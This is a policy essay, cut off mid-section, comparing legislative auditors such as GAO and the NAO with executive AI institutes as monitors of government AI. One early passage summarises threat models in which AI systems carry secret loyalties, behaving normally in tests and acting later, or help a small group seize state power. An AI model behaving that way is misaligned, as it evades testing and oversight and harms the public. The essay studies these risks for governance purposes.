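# Legislative audit and technology offices as monitors of government AI, compared with executive AI institutes

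## Who could monitor government AI, and the case for a legislative body

Government AI monitoring means continually observing how a state uses artificial intelligence (AI), and whether that use shifts power towards a few officials or away from outside checks, and publishing the findings. Police forces, tax authorities, immigration services, intelligence agencies and armed forces are all adopting AI, and someone needs to monitor how they use it. One candidate is a legislative support agency, a permanent, professional body that serves a legislature and reports to it, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the UK National Audit Office (NAO). The other is an executive AI institute, a unit inside a ministry or department that tests AI models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute.

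In the United States, the independence of both GAO and CAISI is in dispute. President Trump has nominated Eric Ueland to lead GAO. Ueland is a deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies' spending and management, including their AI rules. A Senate committee advanced his nomination 8 to 7 on 1 December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration Violated Spending Laws* (2026), and the full Senate may vote before the year ends. A few weeks earlier, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described an informal request that CAISI's officials report to a White House office.

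### Why fewer people might have to agree

A president or general who gives an order needs other people to carry it out, and those people can refuse, stall, resign or talk to a reporter. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, bases its argument on that dependence. Past seizures of power needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and the risk that they would refuse gave some protection. If AI systems can do their work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

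Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes. A head of government could staff the state with AI systems loyal to that one person. Someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests and acts on that loyalty later, perhaps after an army has come to rely on it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for cyber attacks, weapons design or strategic planning, while everyone else has only weaker ones.

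That extreme scenario assumes AI that can match human experts across much of the work of a state. A milder version requires less capable AI. *AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that, without countermeasures, advances in AI will strengthen the US executive at the expense of Congress and the courts. The paper describes several ways this could happen. The law protects civil servants who refuse to break it, and a later administration may prosecute those who complied. Neither incentive applies to software. Insiders exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, whereas engineers will build government AI to keep secrets. Judges can halt an unlawful programme only while it is running, and a fast, coordinated one may be over before anyone reaches a court. It may also be hard to prove that the government was responsible for an action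 taken online.

The three lawyers concede that frontier AI has not yet transformed the federal workforce and that government is slow to adopt software, but they think many of the risks could arise with systems that already exist or are in development. The argument goes back to a lecture by Rozenshtein (2025), *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. DiNapoli (2026) quotes its central claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". If Rozenshtein is right, power can shift without any change in the law, and somebody would have to measure what government does in practice to detect it.

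### What a monitor would count

Four counts follow fairly directly from these mechanisms:

- Enforcement decisions without human approval, such as fines, benefit stops, visa refusals or detentions where no named official approved the individual case.
- The number of people whom automated surveillance covers, set against the number of officers it takes to run it.
- The number of officials who can give a system orders, change its instructions or switch off its logs, and whether anyone outside their chain of command would notice.
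- The number of systems that courts, auditors and legislators cannot inspect, whether because of secrecy rules or because an agency left them off its AI use case inventory, the list that US federal agencies must compile each year.

Suppose an immigration service issues 10,000 detention orders a month, each signed by an officer. Two years later it issues 30,000 a month, and officers still sign 10,000. The error rate may be the same, but two thirds of the orders no longer need anyone's consent. A monitor that checked only accuracy would miss this change.

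A rising count does not prove abuse. O'Keefe and his co-authors see real benefits in presidents being able to carry out the programme they were elected on, and some bureaucratic friction slows work without preventing abuse. The monitor's job is to publish the numbers early enough for legislators, courts and voters to argue about them.

### The candidate hosts

A national auditor examines how public bodies spend money and whether they do what the law requires. GAO is by far the largest of the candidates. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* (2026) puts GAO's budget at more than $900 million and its workforce at nearly 3,000. GAO's head, the Comptroller General, serves for 15 years. The NAO, led by the Comptroller and Auditor General, reports to the House of Commons.

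A technology assessment office studies how a technology is likely to develop and sets out legislators' options. The model for such offices is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995.

A parliamentary science office, such as the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), is a much smaller unit that briefs members of a parliament on science and technology.

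An executive AI institute tests AI models for the government in power. One such institute, CAISI, is part of the Department of Commerce. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older initials are better known.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists ten oversight and advisory groups that already have a role in federal AI, all of them in the executive branch. CAISI is not among them. The closest to a monitor is a subcommittee on machine learning. Its duties include a yearly report to the president's science adviser and other responsible officials on the state of AI applications across the government, but the report covers only unclassified applications. GAO notes that congressional committees may also oversee AI within their jurisdictions, but committees choose when to do so, so their oversight is not continuous.

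### Audit, technology assessment and model testing

An audit uses an agency's own records to check what it has done against stated criteria. The standards GAO follows require auditors to gather enough appropriate evidence to provide a reasonable basis for their findings. In 2021, GAO published criteria for AI covering governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions and procedures for auditors to use at an agency.

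A technology assessment examines a technology's likely effects and the policy options, and it relies mostly on experts and public sources.

If a border agency uses face recognition, an auditor would ask how many matches officers reviewed before they detained someone, whether the agency measured its error rate, and whether it followed its own rules. An assessor would ask how border policing will change once matching a face costs almost nothing, and what a legislature might do about it beforehand. The auditor needs the agency's files and can be refused access, while the assessor can work without them but then can't say what the agency did. Monitoring government AI is closer to audit because it examines what agencies do, but someone with an assessor's habits has to decide which practices are worth measuring before there is a rule against them.

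An audit can also cover less than readers might expect from the term. GAO conducted its 2025 review as a performance audit, but it produced a description of 94 requirements on federal agencies and of the ten groups. Its auditors did not set out to examine how any particular system affects the people it is used on.

Evaluators test an AI model by giving it tasks and recording what it can do, for instance whether it can help with a cyber attack. The results describe the model under test conditions but cannot show what an agency does with it, because that depends on the data the agency connects, the instructions it writes, the authority it gives the output and the staff it keeps to check that output. The same model, with the same test scores, can summarise letters from the public in one office and rank people for deportation in another.

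*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should look beyond testing and link different kinds of information about AI after its release, such as records of use and records of incidents, to each other and to specific remedies. It compares this to the monitoring of medicines, where the US Food and Drug Administration connects effects across a population to the observations of individual doctors and can add a warning label as a result. The analogy is only partial, because the drug regulator watches companies, while a monitor of government AI has to watch the state, which may also pay the monitor's staff.

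### The case for a legislative body in six premises

The argument for giving the task to a legislative body breaks down into six premises.

1. *The monitored must not control the monitor.* Whoever can dismiss the head of a monitor, cut its budget or edit its findings can silence it. An executive that uses AI should not hold those powers over the body that reports on the use.
2. *Legislative bodies are free of executive control.* They answer to a legislature, which has its own reasons to want to know what the executive is doing. This is a matter of degree. The US president nominates the Comptroller General, and British ministers normally command a majority in the House to which the NAO reports.
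3. *They can see what matters.* A monitor needs contracts, logs, instructions and officials who will talk, in secret programmes as well as open ones. When GAO was preparing its 2025 review, officials at OMB and at the White House science office declined to meet its auditors, though the science office did send written comments.
4. *They can understand it.* Auditors must be able to tell from the material whether a system did what the agency claims. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether GAO is equipped for this.
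5. *Both parties believe them.* A finding that one side dismisses as the other side's propaganda settles nothing, and a monitor of executive power will always be reporting on somebody's president or prime minister.
6. *Their reports change something.* An agency has to alter a system, or a legislature has to alter the agency's money or powers. Otherwise the monitor is keeping a diary.

Only the first premise is a principle. The rest are factual claims that may hold for one body but not another, and may stop being true. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* (2026) notes that OMB's director, Russell Vought, has said that GAO "shouldn't exist", and his deputy may soon be running it. The second premise should therefore be checked against current facts rather than taken from a textbook.

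The premises also fail in different ways. If auditors cannot get into intelligence agencies, the case fails for intelligence but may still hold for tax. More staff might fix the problem if auditors can see everything and understand none of it, but not if half the legislature has stopped believing them. The argument needs legislative bodies only to do better than the alternative, even if they do not do well on all six counts.

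### The case for an executive institute

Executive AI institutes have serious advantages, starting with technical staff. People who can analyze the inner workings of a modern AI model earn more than legislatures pay. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can hire them. GAO's science and technology team, which took on OTA's old mission in 2019, has grown from 49 people to more than 100, but it also has to cover the rest of science and technology.

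This matters most for the secret loyalties in the Forethought analysis. An auditor might find an agency's forms and approvals all in order, because the fault would lie inside the model. Finding it would take people who can test the model directly, and even they might fail.

CAISI also has the developers' cooperation. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (2026), it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can test the model's underlying capabilities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in updated form, so CAISI has agreements with five developers. A company may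 well hesitate to give the same access to a body whose job is to publish its findings.

The third advantage is closeness to the security services. NIST says that the agreements allow testing in classified settings and that evaluators from across government can take part, with a taskforce of national security experts to share what they learn. A concentration of power would be most dangerous in military and intelligence uses, which are also the uses outsiders see least, so a monitor that already has clearances and working relationships there has a large advantage. Associated Press reports that some people defend CAISI's recent move towards the White House on similar grounds, because being nearer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

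These advantages may only partly carry over to monitoring the government itself. The staff could do the work, since an institute that can test a developer's model could test the same model inside a tax office. Cooperation is more doubtful. Developers agreed to have their products examined, and CAISI's designated role is to be industry's main point of contact on commercial systems. The government is also a customer of these developers, who have little to gain from helping to embarrass it. The security services talk to an institute that helps them, but might say much less to one that published a count of their unapproved decisions.

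The staffing argument is also stronger in Britain than in the United States. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

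## Whom the monitor answers to

Calling a watchdog independent may mean that the executive did not choose its head, cannot dismiss its head, does not decide what it examines, or does not control its budget. A body can meet one of these conditions and not another. For example, the US president nominates the Comptroller General but cannot dismiss them.

The appointment of the monitor's head happens once in ten or fifteen years and affects everything after it. The power to dismiss the head has a constant effect, since a head who fears for the job may soften a report without being asked. Whoever sets the work programme decides which AI systems the monitor examines, and its funder decides how many.

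| Body | Who appoints the head | Who can remove the head | Who sets the work programme | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends names | Congress, by impeachment or by joint resolution for listed causes | The Comptroller General, either House of Congress, or a committee with jurisdiction | Congress, in its yearly budget for the legislative branch |
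| NAO | The monarch, at the request of the House of Commons; the prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee must agree on the name | The monarch, at the request of both Houses of Parliament | The Comptroller and Auditor General | The House of Commons, on a proposal from a commission of MPs |
| CAISI | The administration | The administration | The Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | Congress, through the Commerce Department's budget |
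| AI Security Institute | The government | The government | Its directors, under ministers | Parliament, through the government's budget |
| US inspectors general | The president with the Senate's consent, or the agency head in smaller agencies | Whoever made the appointment, after notifying Congress | The inspector general, though a few department heads can block an audit on security grounds | Congress, through the agency's budget |

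### The Government Accountability Office

GAO's weak point is the appointment of its head, the comptroller general. Under the law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Comptroller General and Deputy Comptroller General*, a commission that includes the Speaker of the House recommends candidates to the president when the post falls vacant. WFTV reports that the commission has ten members and that the statute calls for at least three names. Congressional leaders therefore have a part in the choice, but the president makes the nomination. This year's nominee, a White House budget official, reached the Senate without the usual review.

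The president has less influence over a vacancy. Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025. Shortly before then, Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* argued that Trump probably could not install an acting head, because the law passes the job to GAO's second-in-command. Orice W. Brown has been acting Comptroller General since 30 December 2025, according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*.

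Congress can remove a Comptroller General, the head of GAO, by impeachment or by a joint resolution after notice and a hearing. FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 703* lists the permitted causes for a joint resolution: permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, and a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each House to override him. The president cannot dismiss a Comptroller General, and Congress, which has never removed one, would struggle to do so against the president's wishes.

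This protection is weakest when one party holds both chambers and the presidency. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* cites a remark by Bobby Kogan, a budget analyst at the Center for American Progress, that a Comptroller General confirmed now for 15 years could still lose the post in 2029 if Democrats then controlled all three. A Republican president and Congress could likewise remove a Comptroller General who annoyed the president. A monitor of executive power is probably needed most under single-party control.

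The work programme is more open to direction from Congress. Under section 717 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, the Comptroller General may evaluate the results of a government programme on their own initiative, and must do so when either House orders it or a committee with jurisdiction over the programme asks. In practice, GAO spends most of its time on committee requests and duties written into law. GAO's protocols give a request from a committee's senior minority member the same standing as one from its chair, which matters when the president's party runs the committee. But the statute does not require this, so a new Comptroller General could drop it.

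GAO's power to start work without a request is valuable for monitoring government AI because the counts are useful only if GAO repeats them every year, even when no committee wants to know. A law requiring a yearly report would be safer still, since it would also bind a reluctant Comptroller General. Section 717 also lets a committee ask GAO for help working out how to measure a programme, including who should report the figures, how often, and whether to run a pilot. A committee that wanted to know how many detention orders no officer had approved could start by asking for this help.

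Agencies that GAO audits can dispute a draft report but cannot rewrite it. Federal law lets GAO send an agency a draft for comment, but GAO may not delay the report because the agency has missed the deadline to respond. If comments lead GAO to change a finding significantly, the final report must describe the change and explain the reasons for it.

Legislative offices such as GAO are independent of the executive only because they depend on Congress, which funds them. The president must include GAO's request in his budget unchanged, although he can veto the spending bill. Congress is the greater danger to these offices, and it ended OTA in 1995 by not funding it.

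In 2025, the White House tried to place a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), its cost-cutting unit, inside GAO. GAO turned the team away and, as Colorado Politics reports, wrote that it was "not subject to DOGE or Executive Orders", an answer that an executive branch agency could not have given.

### Why GAO can report but not give orders

Congress's power to remove the Comptroller General limits the duties it can give him, as the Supreme Court explained in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The case concerned a 1985 law that set a declining annual limit on the federal deficit. If the deficit seemed likely to exceed the limit, OMB and the Congressional Budget Office would estimate the gap and calculate cuts for each programme. They would send their figures to the Comptroller General, then Charles Bowsher, who would review them and report his own conclusions to the president.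 The president had to order the cuts in that report unchanged.

Mike Synar, a Democratic congressman, challenged the law along with other members and a union of federal employees. They won in the lower court. The summary on FindLaw gives that court's reason: the law gave the Comptroller General executive functions, and Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who performs them. The Supreme Court upheld the result by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion for the Court went roughly as follows:

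1. The Constitution allows Congress to remove an officer who executes the law only by impeachment.
2. Once in office, an officer has to worry about whoever can dismiss him, whoever it was that appointed him.
3. Congress can dismiss the Comptroller General by joint resolution, for causes as elastic as inefficiency. He is therefore Congress's officer, even though a president appointed him.
4. Interpreting the budget law, deciding what cuts it required and binding the president to them amounted to executing the law.
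5. Congress was therefore executing the law through an officer it controlled, which the Constitution forbids.

Justice Harry Blackmun, who dissented, wanted the Court to strike down the removal power and leave Comptroller General Bowsher his budget role. The Court instead ended that role, and a fallback procedure that Congress had written into the Act took effect. Justice Byron White, the other dissenter, doubted that the removal power made the Comptroller General subservient to Congress, since Congress could use it only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each House.

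White may well have been right about the politics, but the majority's rule still limits any monitor inside GAO. Such a monitor may examine an agency's fraud-detection software, publish what it finds and recommend that Congress act. Congress could not authorize the Comptroller General to switch the software off, fine the agency, or license AI systems before agencies use them. To give a body such powers, Congress would have to give up any power to remove its head except by impeachment, and the president would then have a strong claim to the removal power. It would therefore be very hard to design an American monitor that is both independent of the president and able to give agencies orders.

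### The National Audit Office

The UK has no equivalent of *Bowsher*, because ministers sit in Parliament. This overlap between the branches makes independence harder to arrange, since a government with a majority in the House of Commons could in principle use it against its own auditor. British law guards against this by requiring the consent of people outside the government.

The National Audit Act 1983 made the Comptroller and Auditor General an officer of the House of Commons, and the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 set most of the present rules. The monarch appoints the Comptroller and Auditor General at the Commons' request, for a single term of ten years. Only the prime minister can propose the motion for that request, and only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which takes evidence on the National Audit Office's reports. The chair is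 an opposition MP, so the government and the opposition can each block a candidate. Removal requires a request from both Houses, and no party normally has a majority in the Lords. Because the term cannot be renewed, the Comptroller and Auditor General has no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment.

The UK Comptroller and Auditor General has complete discretion over what to examine and how. The Public Accounts Committee can make suggestions, which the auditor must consider but need not follow. The US Comptroller General has less discretion, because a congressional committee with jurisdiction can require an evaluation.

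The NAO's budget also goes through the Commons. The Public Accounts Commission, which is separate from the Public Accounts Committee, reviews the proposed budget and puts it to the House. The Commission consists of the committee's chair, the Leader of the House and seven other MPs, none of whom can be a minister. The Treasury can advise the Commission but cannot set the figure. On all four tests, the NAO is at least as free of ministers as GAO is of the president, and on appointment it is clearly freer.

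### The bar on questioning policy

This freedom comes with a narrower remit for the NAO. The 1983 Act lets the auditor examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness with which a department has used its resources, but does not entitle the auditor to question the merits of the department's policy objectives. For example, the auditor may report that a prison-building programme is late and over budget, but not that the country needs fewer prisons.

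A conventional audit of economy, efficiency and effectiveness could record as a saving a change that a monitor of political power is supposed to notice. Suppose a department has software that stops benefit payments when it detects possible fraud, and an officer approves each decision. The department then removes the officers. Payments stop sooner, salary costs fall and the department meets its fraud target, so the change may look like a success on all three criteria. But it also removes every person who could have refused to carry out an improper instruction.

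The NAO could still count and publish the number of decisions that no official approved, because the bar protects objectives and that number is a fact about method. It could also ask whether the department had weighed the risks of removing officers from the decisions, and check whether the law allowed their removal. MPs would decide whether the result is acceptable in a democracy. This division of work is reasonable, and it also protects the auditor, since ministers find it harder to dismiss a report as opposition politics when its author has taken no position on their policy.

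Two gaps remain. First, if ministers openly adopt central control as their objective, for example by announcing that one Downing Street unit will direct every department's AI systems, the auditor can assess how well the unit works but not whether it should exist. Second, auditors tend to follow the money, so they may miss cheap software that is given a great deal of authority. Parliament could close both gaps by giving the NAO a separate duty to report on who can direct government AI and who can check it, without asking it for an opinion on policy.

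Section 717 contains no such bar. GAO evaluates a programme's results and can recommend changes in the law. This gives it more freedom, but using that freedom risks making it look partisan.

### CAISI

By contrast, no rule separates an institute inside the executive from the people it would monitor. CAISI took its present form when the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced plans to reform the US AI Safety Institute under a new name. It got its latest name after a presidential directive in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the order directs the executive branch to replace the words "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. GAO can keep using the term because it is a legislative agency.

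Its leadership has been just as easy to change. Collin Burns left as director in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that the director of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, then became acting head. A Commerce official told reporters that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, so his departure alone proves little about political pressure. Burns's departure is stronger evidence of such pressure, if the Post's account is right.

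CAISI's reporting line has also moved towards the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports, citing The Information, that in the spring of 2026 the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI staff to the White House to report to them. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This arrangement may be sensible for an institute that helps the president decide how to handle new AI models, but an institute that counted how many decisions the president's agencies had handed to software would be supervised by the administration it was reporting on.

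CAISI does not have that job. In the remit that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out, its duties beyond acting as industry's contact are to:

- help develop voluntary standards and security guidance;
- evaluate models for risks to national security, such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- compare American systems with foreign ones, and look for hidden behaviour in those of adversaries;
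- work on evaluation methods with other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against what NIST regards as burdensome regulation.

None of this covers how the US government uses AI. The search for backdoors is relevant to the secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors fear, but it concerns adversaries' systems. CAISI comes closest to covering government use through an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. According to NIST, the agreement supports evaluating AI at the procurement stage for USAi, which offers AI tools to federal agencies. These evaluations could catch a bad model before an agency buys it, but they don't continue after the purchase.

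MeriTalk reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making CAISI a permanent unit within NIST. This would make the institute harder to abolish but would do little by itself to make it independent, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department. The law would also need to specify who can dismiss the director and who decides what to publish.

### The AI Security Institute

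The British institute has been steadier and better funded, but ministers have similar control over it. In late November 2026 its website still described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had merged that department with the business department in July, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The government also funds the institute and can choose not to renew that funding. In October ministers announced another £120 million for it as part of their budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

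The institute has close ties to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her, as adviser, with supporting AI work across the public sector. This is not improper for an institute that tests companies' models, but if it had been monitoring the government's AI, its chief technology officer would have been checking policies she had helped to shape.

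In late November, the institute's directors briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and 10 Downing Street used it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* to support his call for international rules. He would also decide whether to publish a letter that warned about his own departments, and he would have less reason to do so.

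The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to understand the "capabilities and impacts of advanced AI" and to develop and test ways of reducing the risks. The institute could stretch "impacts" to cover the state's own use of AI, but the mission does not mention it. Similarly, the four safeguards that Burnham proposed in November would have independent experts check developers, but include no matching check on governments.

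It also relies on voluntary agreements with companies for access to their models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said the institute was testing the latest generation. If the institute had to test a model used in a British tax office, the developer's permission, and perhaps a foreign government's, might matter as much as that of British ministers.

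### Inspectors general

American agencies already have inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside a department and report to both its head and Congress. Unlike CAISI, they examine what agencies do. Because they work inside the department, they are closer to its records and staff than GAO or any other outside auditor. They also choose most of their own work. An inspector general at an immigration agency could follow one AI system from its purchase to its use in individual cases.

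The problem is that the president can dismiss the inspectors general he appoints, provided he gives Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Colorado Politics reports that Trump fired or demoted at least 20 inspectors general in 2025. Several sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the notice rule, but she did not reinstate them, partly because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. The rule gives Congress time to object, but it does not keep an inspector general in office if Congress stays silent.

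In the UK, at least, Parliament could give a monitor of government AI better legal protection without moving it out of the executive. It did this for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, by establishing it in law through the same 2011 Act that reformed the NAO. The Treasury pays for the office, but the chancellor needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair.

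The American record is less encouraging. The head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, had a five-year term and could lawfully be removed only for cause, but Trump dismissed him in 2025 anyway. That spring, Trump also tried to put acting appointees into the Library of Congress and the Copyright Office, but they were unable to take over. Republican leaders in both chambers backed the refusal to let them do so, according to Colorado Politics. Placing an American monitor in the legislative branch therefore gives it protection that a statute recently failed to give an executive office, as long as congressional leaders are willing to defend it.

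## The right to see government records

Protecting a monitor from dismissal achieves little if agencies can keep their files from it. GAO would need case files, system logs and the rules on when an officer must sign in order to count the detention orders that no officer approved. Congress gave GAO a right to agency records in 1921 and a way to enforce it in court in 1980. But several agencies have refused or ignored GAO's requests since January 2025, and GAO has mostly responded by reporting what it could not find out.

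### From a request to a lawsuit

The right comes from section 716 of title 31, the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. Each agency must give GAO the information it requires about the agency's duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances, and GAO may inspect the agency's records to get it. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, GAO can take these steps:

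1. It writes to the head of the agency, stating its legal authority and its reason for wanting the record.
2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why.
3. If GAO still hasn't been able to inspect the record after those 20 days, it may report the refusal to the president, the OMB director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress.
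4. Twenty days after that report, it may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington.
5. If GAO wins, the court can punish an agency head who disobeys its order for contempt.

A dispute could therefore reach a judge about six weeks after GAO's written demand. But the suit can only produce records, and section 716 offers no similar remedy when an official refuses an interview. That matters for AI because GAO may learn from a log that an agency stopped requiring an officer's signature, but not who decided this or why.

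GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to the Comptroller General. The president or the OMB director can also block a suit by certifying, within 20 days of GAO's report, both that the agency could withhold the record under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal advice or its exemption for law enforcement files, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government".

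Certification could cover much of what an AI monitor wants to see. A memo recommending that a department remove officers from benefit decisions is internal advice, and the logs of a system that ranks people for deportation may be law enforcement records. The OMB director also heads the office that writes agencies' AI rules. But neither the president nor the director can delegate the certification, and whoever signs it must give Congress a complete explanation. Certification stops only the lawsuit, so the agency still has a legal duty to give GAO the information.

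### *Walker v. Cheney*

In 2001 President George W. Bush set up a task force under Vice President Dick Cheney to write a national energy policy. Democrats John Dingell and Henry Waxman, the senior minority members of two House committees, asked GAO to find out whom the task force had met. Cheney's office handed over some papers on costs and refused most of the rest. Comptroller General David Walker dropped his request for minutes and notes but still wanted the names, dates and subjects of the meetings. He followed the steps in section 716 and sued in February 2002. GAO had never before taken a federal official to court for records.

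Judge John Bates dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* that December without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He held that Walker lacked standing, because a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury and Walker had lost nothing personally. Walker was acting for Congress, and Bates thought Congress's general interest in information that might help it legislate was too vague to count as an injury. Neither House nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorised the suit. Bates relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress could not challenge a law they said had weakened their votes.

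GAO did not appeal. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, but Section 716 sends every such suit to the same trial court, so a loss on appeal would have bound all later cases. But Walker also said that GAO would want the support of a full committee before it sued again. The majority party controls the committees, so GAO's threat to sue is least credible when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

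In 2017 Congress amended section 716 to state that GAO's authority to obtain records includes bringing civil actions, and directed courts to recognise that authority until Congress repeals it. This answers part of Bates's reasoning, since GAO can now show that Congress wanted it to be able to sue. It may not be enough, because the Constitution requires an injury and Congress cannot remove that requirement by statute. In 2020 the full appeals court in Washington held, in *Committee on the Judiciary v. McGahn*, that a House committee had standing to enforce its own subpoena. A GAO suit backed by a committee would probably do better than Walker's did, but one based on a minority request would still be risky.

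### What GAO could see of DOGE

The closest recent test of GAO's access to records is its series of audits of DOGE, the White House's cost-cutting unit. The audits concern people's access to data systems rather than AI, but the auditors asked for the kind of records an AI monitor would need, showing who could use a system, what they could do in it, who approved their access and what they did. GAO began three of the audits in March 2025 with the same legal powers but got very different results.

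The Treasury audit went best. For GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (April 2026), auditors examined the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which processes most federal payments. They read the tickets in which staff had requested access for DOGE employees and checked them against the account permissions in the payment systems. They also reviewed system logs and the bureau's forensic analysis of a DOGE employee's laptop, and interviewed security officials and database administrators.

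This allowed GAO to establish that the bureau had mistakenly given the employee's account the power to change data in one payment system for about a day, when it had meant to give read-only access. GAO found no evidence that the employee had changed anything. The employee had also sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. The bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked.

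Even here, the auditors found that some of the records they needed did not exist. A second DOGE employee had no account and watched "over the shoulder" while bureau staff opened payment systems on request. The logs were not linked to the person watching, so the bureau could not give GAO a full list of what this employee had seen. The same problem could arise with AI if an official directed a system through a subordinate's account, or if an agency did not log the instructions people gave it. A right to inspect records therefore needs to come with a duty on agencies to create them.

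GAO also obtained records from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labour law. In GAO's *Department Of Government Efficiency* (2026), auditors checked sign-in logs and found no sign that two DOGE staff had entered the board's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. But public concern had arisen from a whistleblower's allegation that DOGE took data in March. The audit did not address that allegation, because GAO left March out to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general.

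The personnel audit depended on more agencies and on the White House. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in August, examined whether people who had worked for DOGE from within the Executive Office of the President had completed ethics training and filed financial disclosures. GAO asked 25 agencies for information. Nine supplied documents, and six said nobody there met the criteria. The other ten had provided nothing by 23 July 2026. One of them, the Department of Homeland Security, sent documents the next day in response to a January request, too late for GAO to use.

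The White House answered some questions but gave GAO no documents or interviews. GAO still identified 206 people, partly from court filings and officials' public statements. That method works best when someone else's lawsuit has already forced the government to disclose the facts. GAO could not use it to determine how many of the 206 had completed training or filed disclosures.

GAO published the results of the third audit on 29 September in *DOGE* (2026). Over 18 months, it had asked six agencies which systems their DOGE teams could use and whether the teams had followed security rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Department of Education, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, but did not give GAO enough information to determine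 what the teams could do in them. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not say which systems their teams could use.

Three agencies supplied some documents about security controls. The Department of Education, for instance, produced signed security rules for five of its six team members and did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth, according to the summary of GAO's *DOGE*. The CFPB and the SEC said they had found no security or privacy incidents, but GAO could not verify this because they would not let it into the systems that track incidents and user activity, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. Without logs, an auditor would likewise be unable to verify an agency's claim that an officer reviews every decision its software makes.

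### The reasons agencies gave

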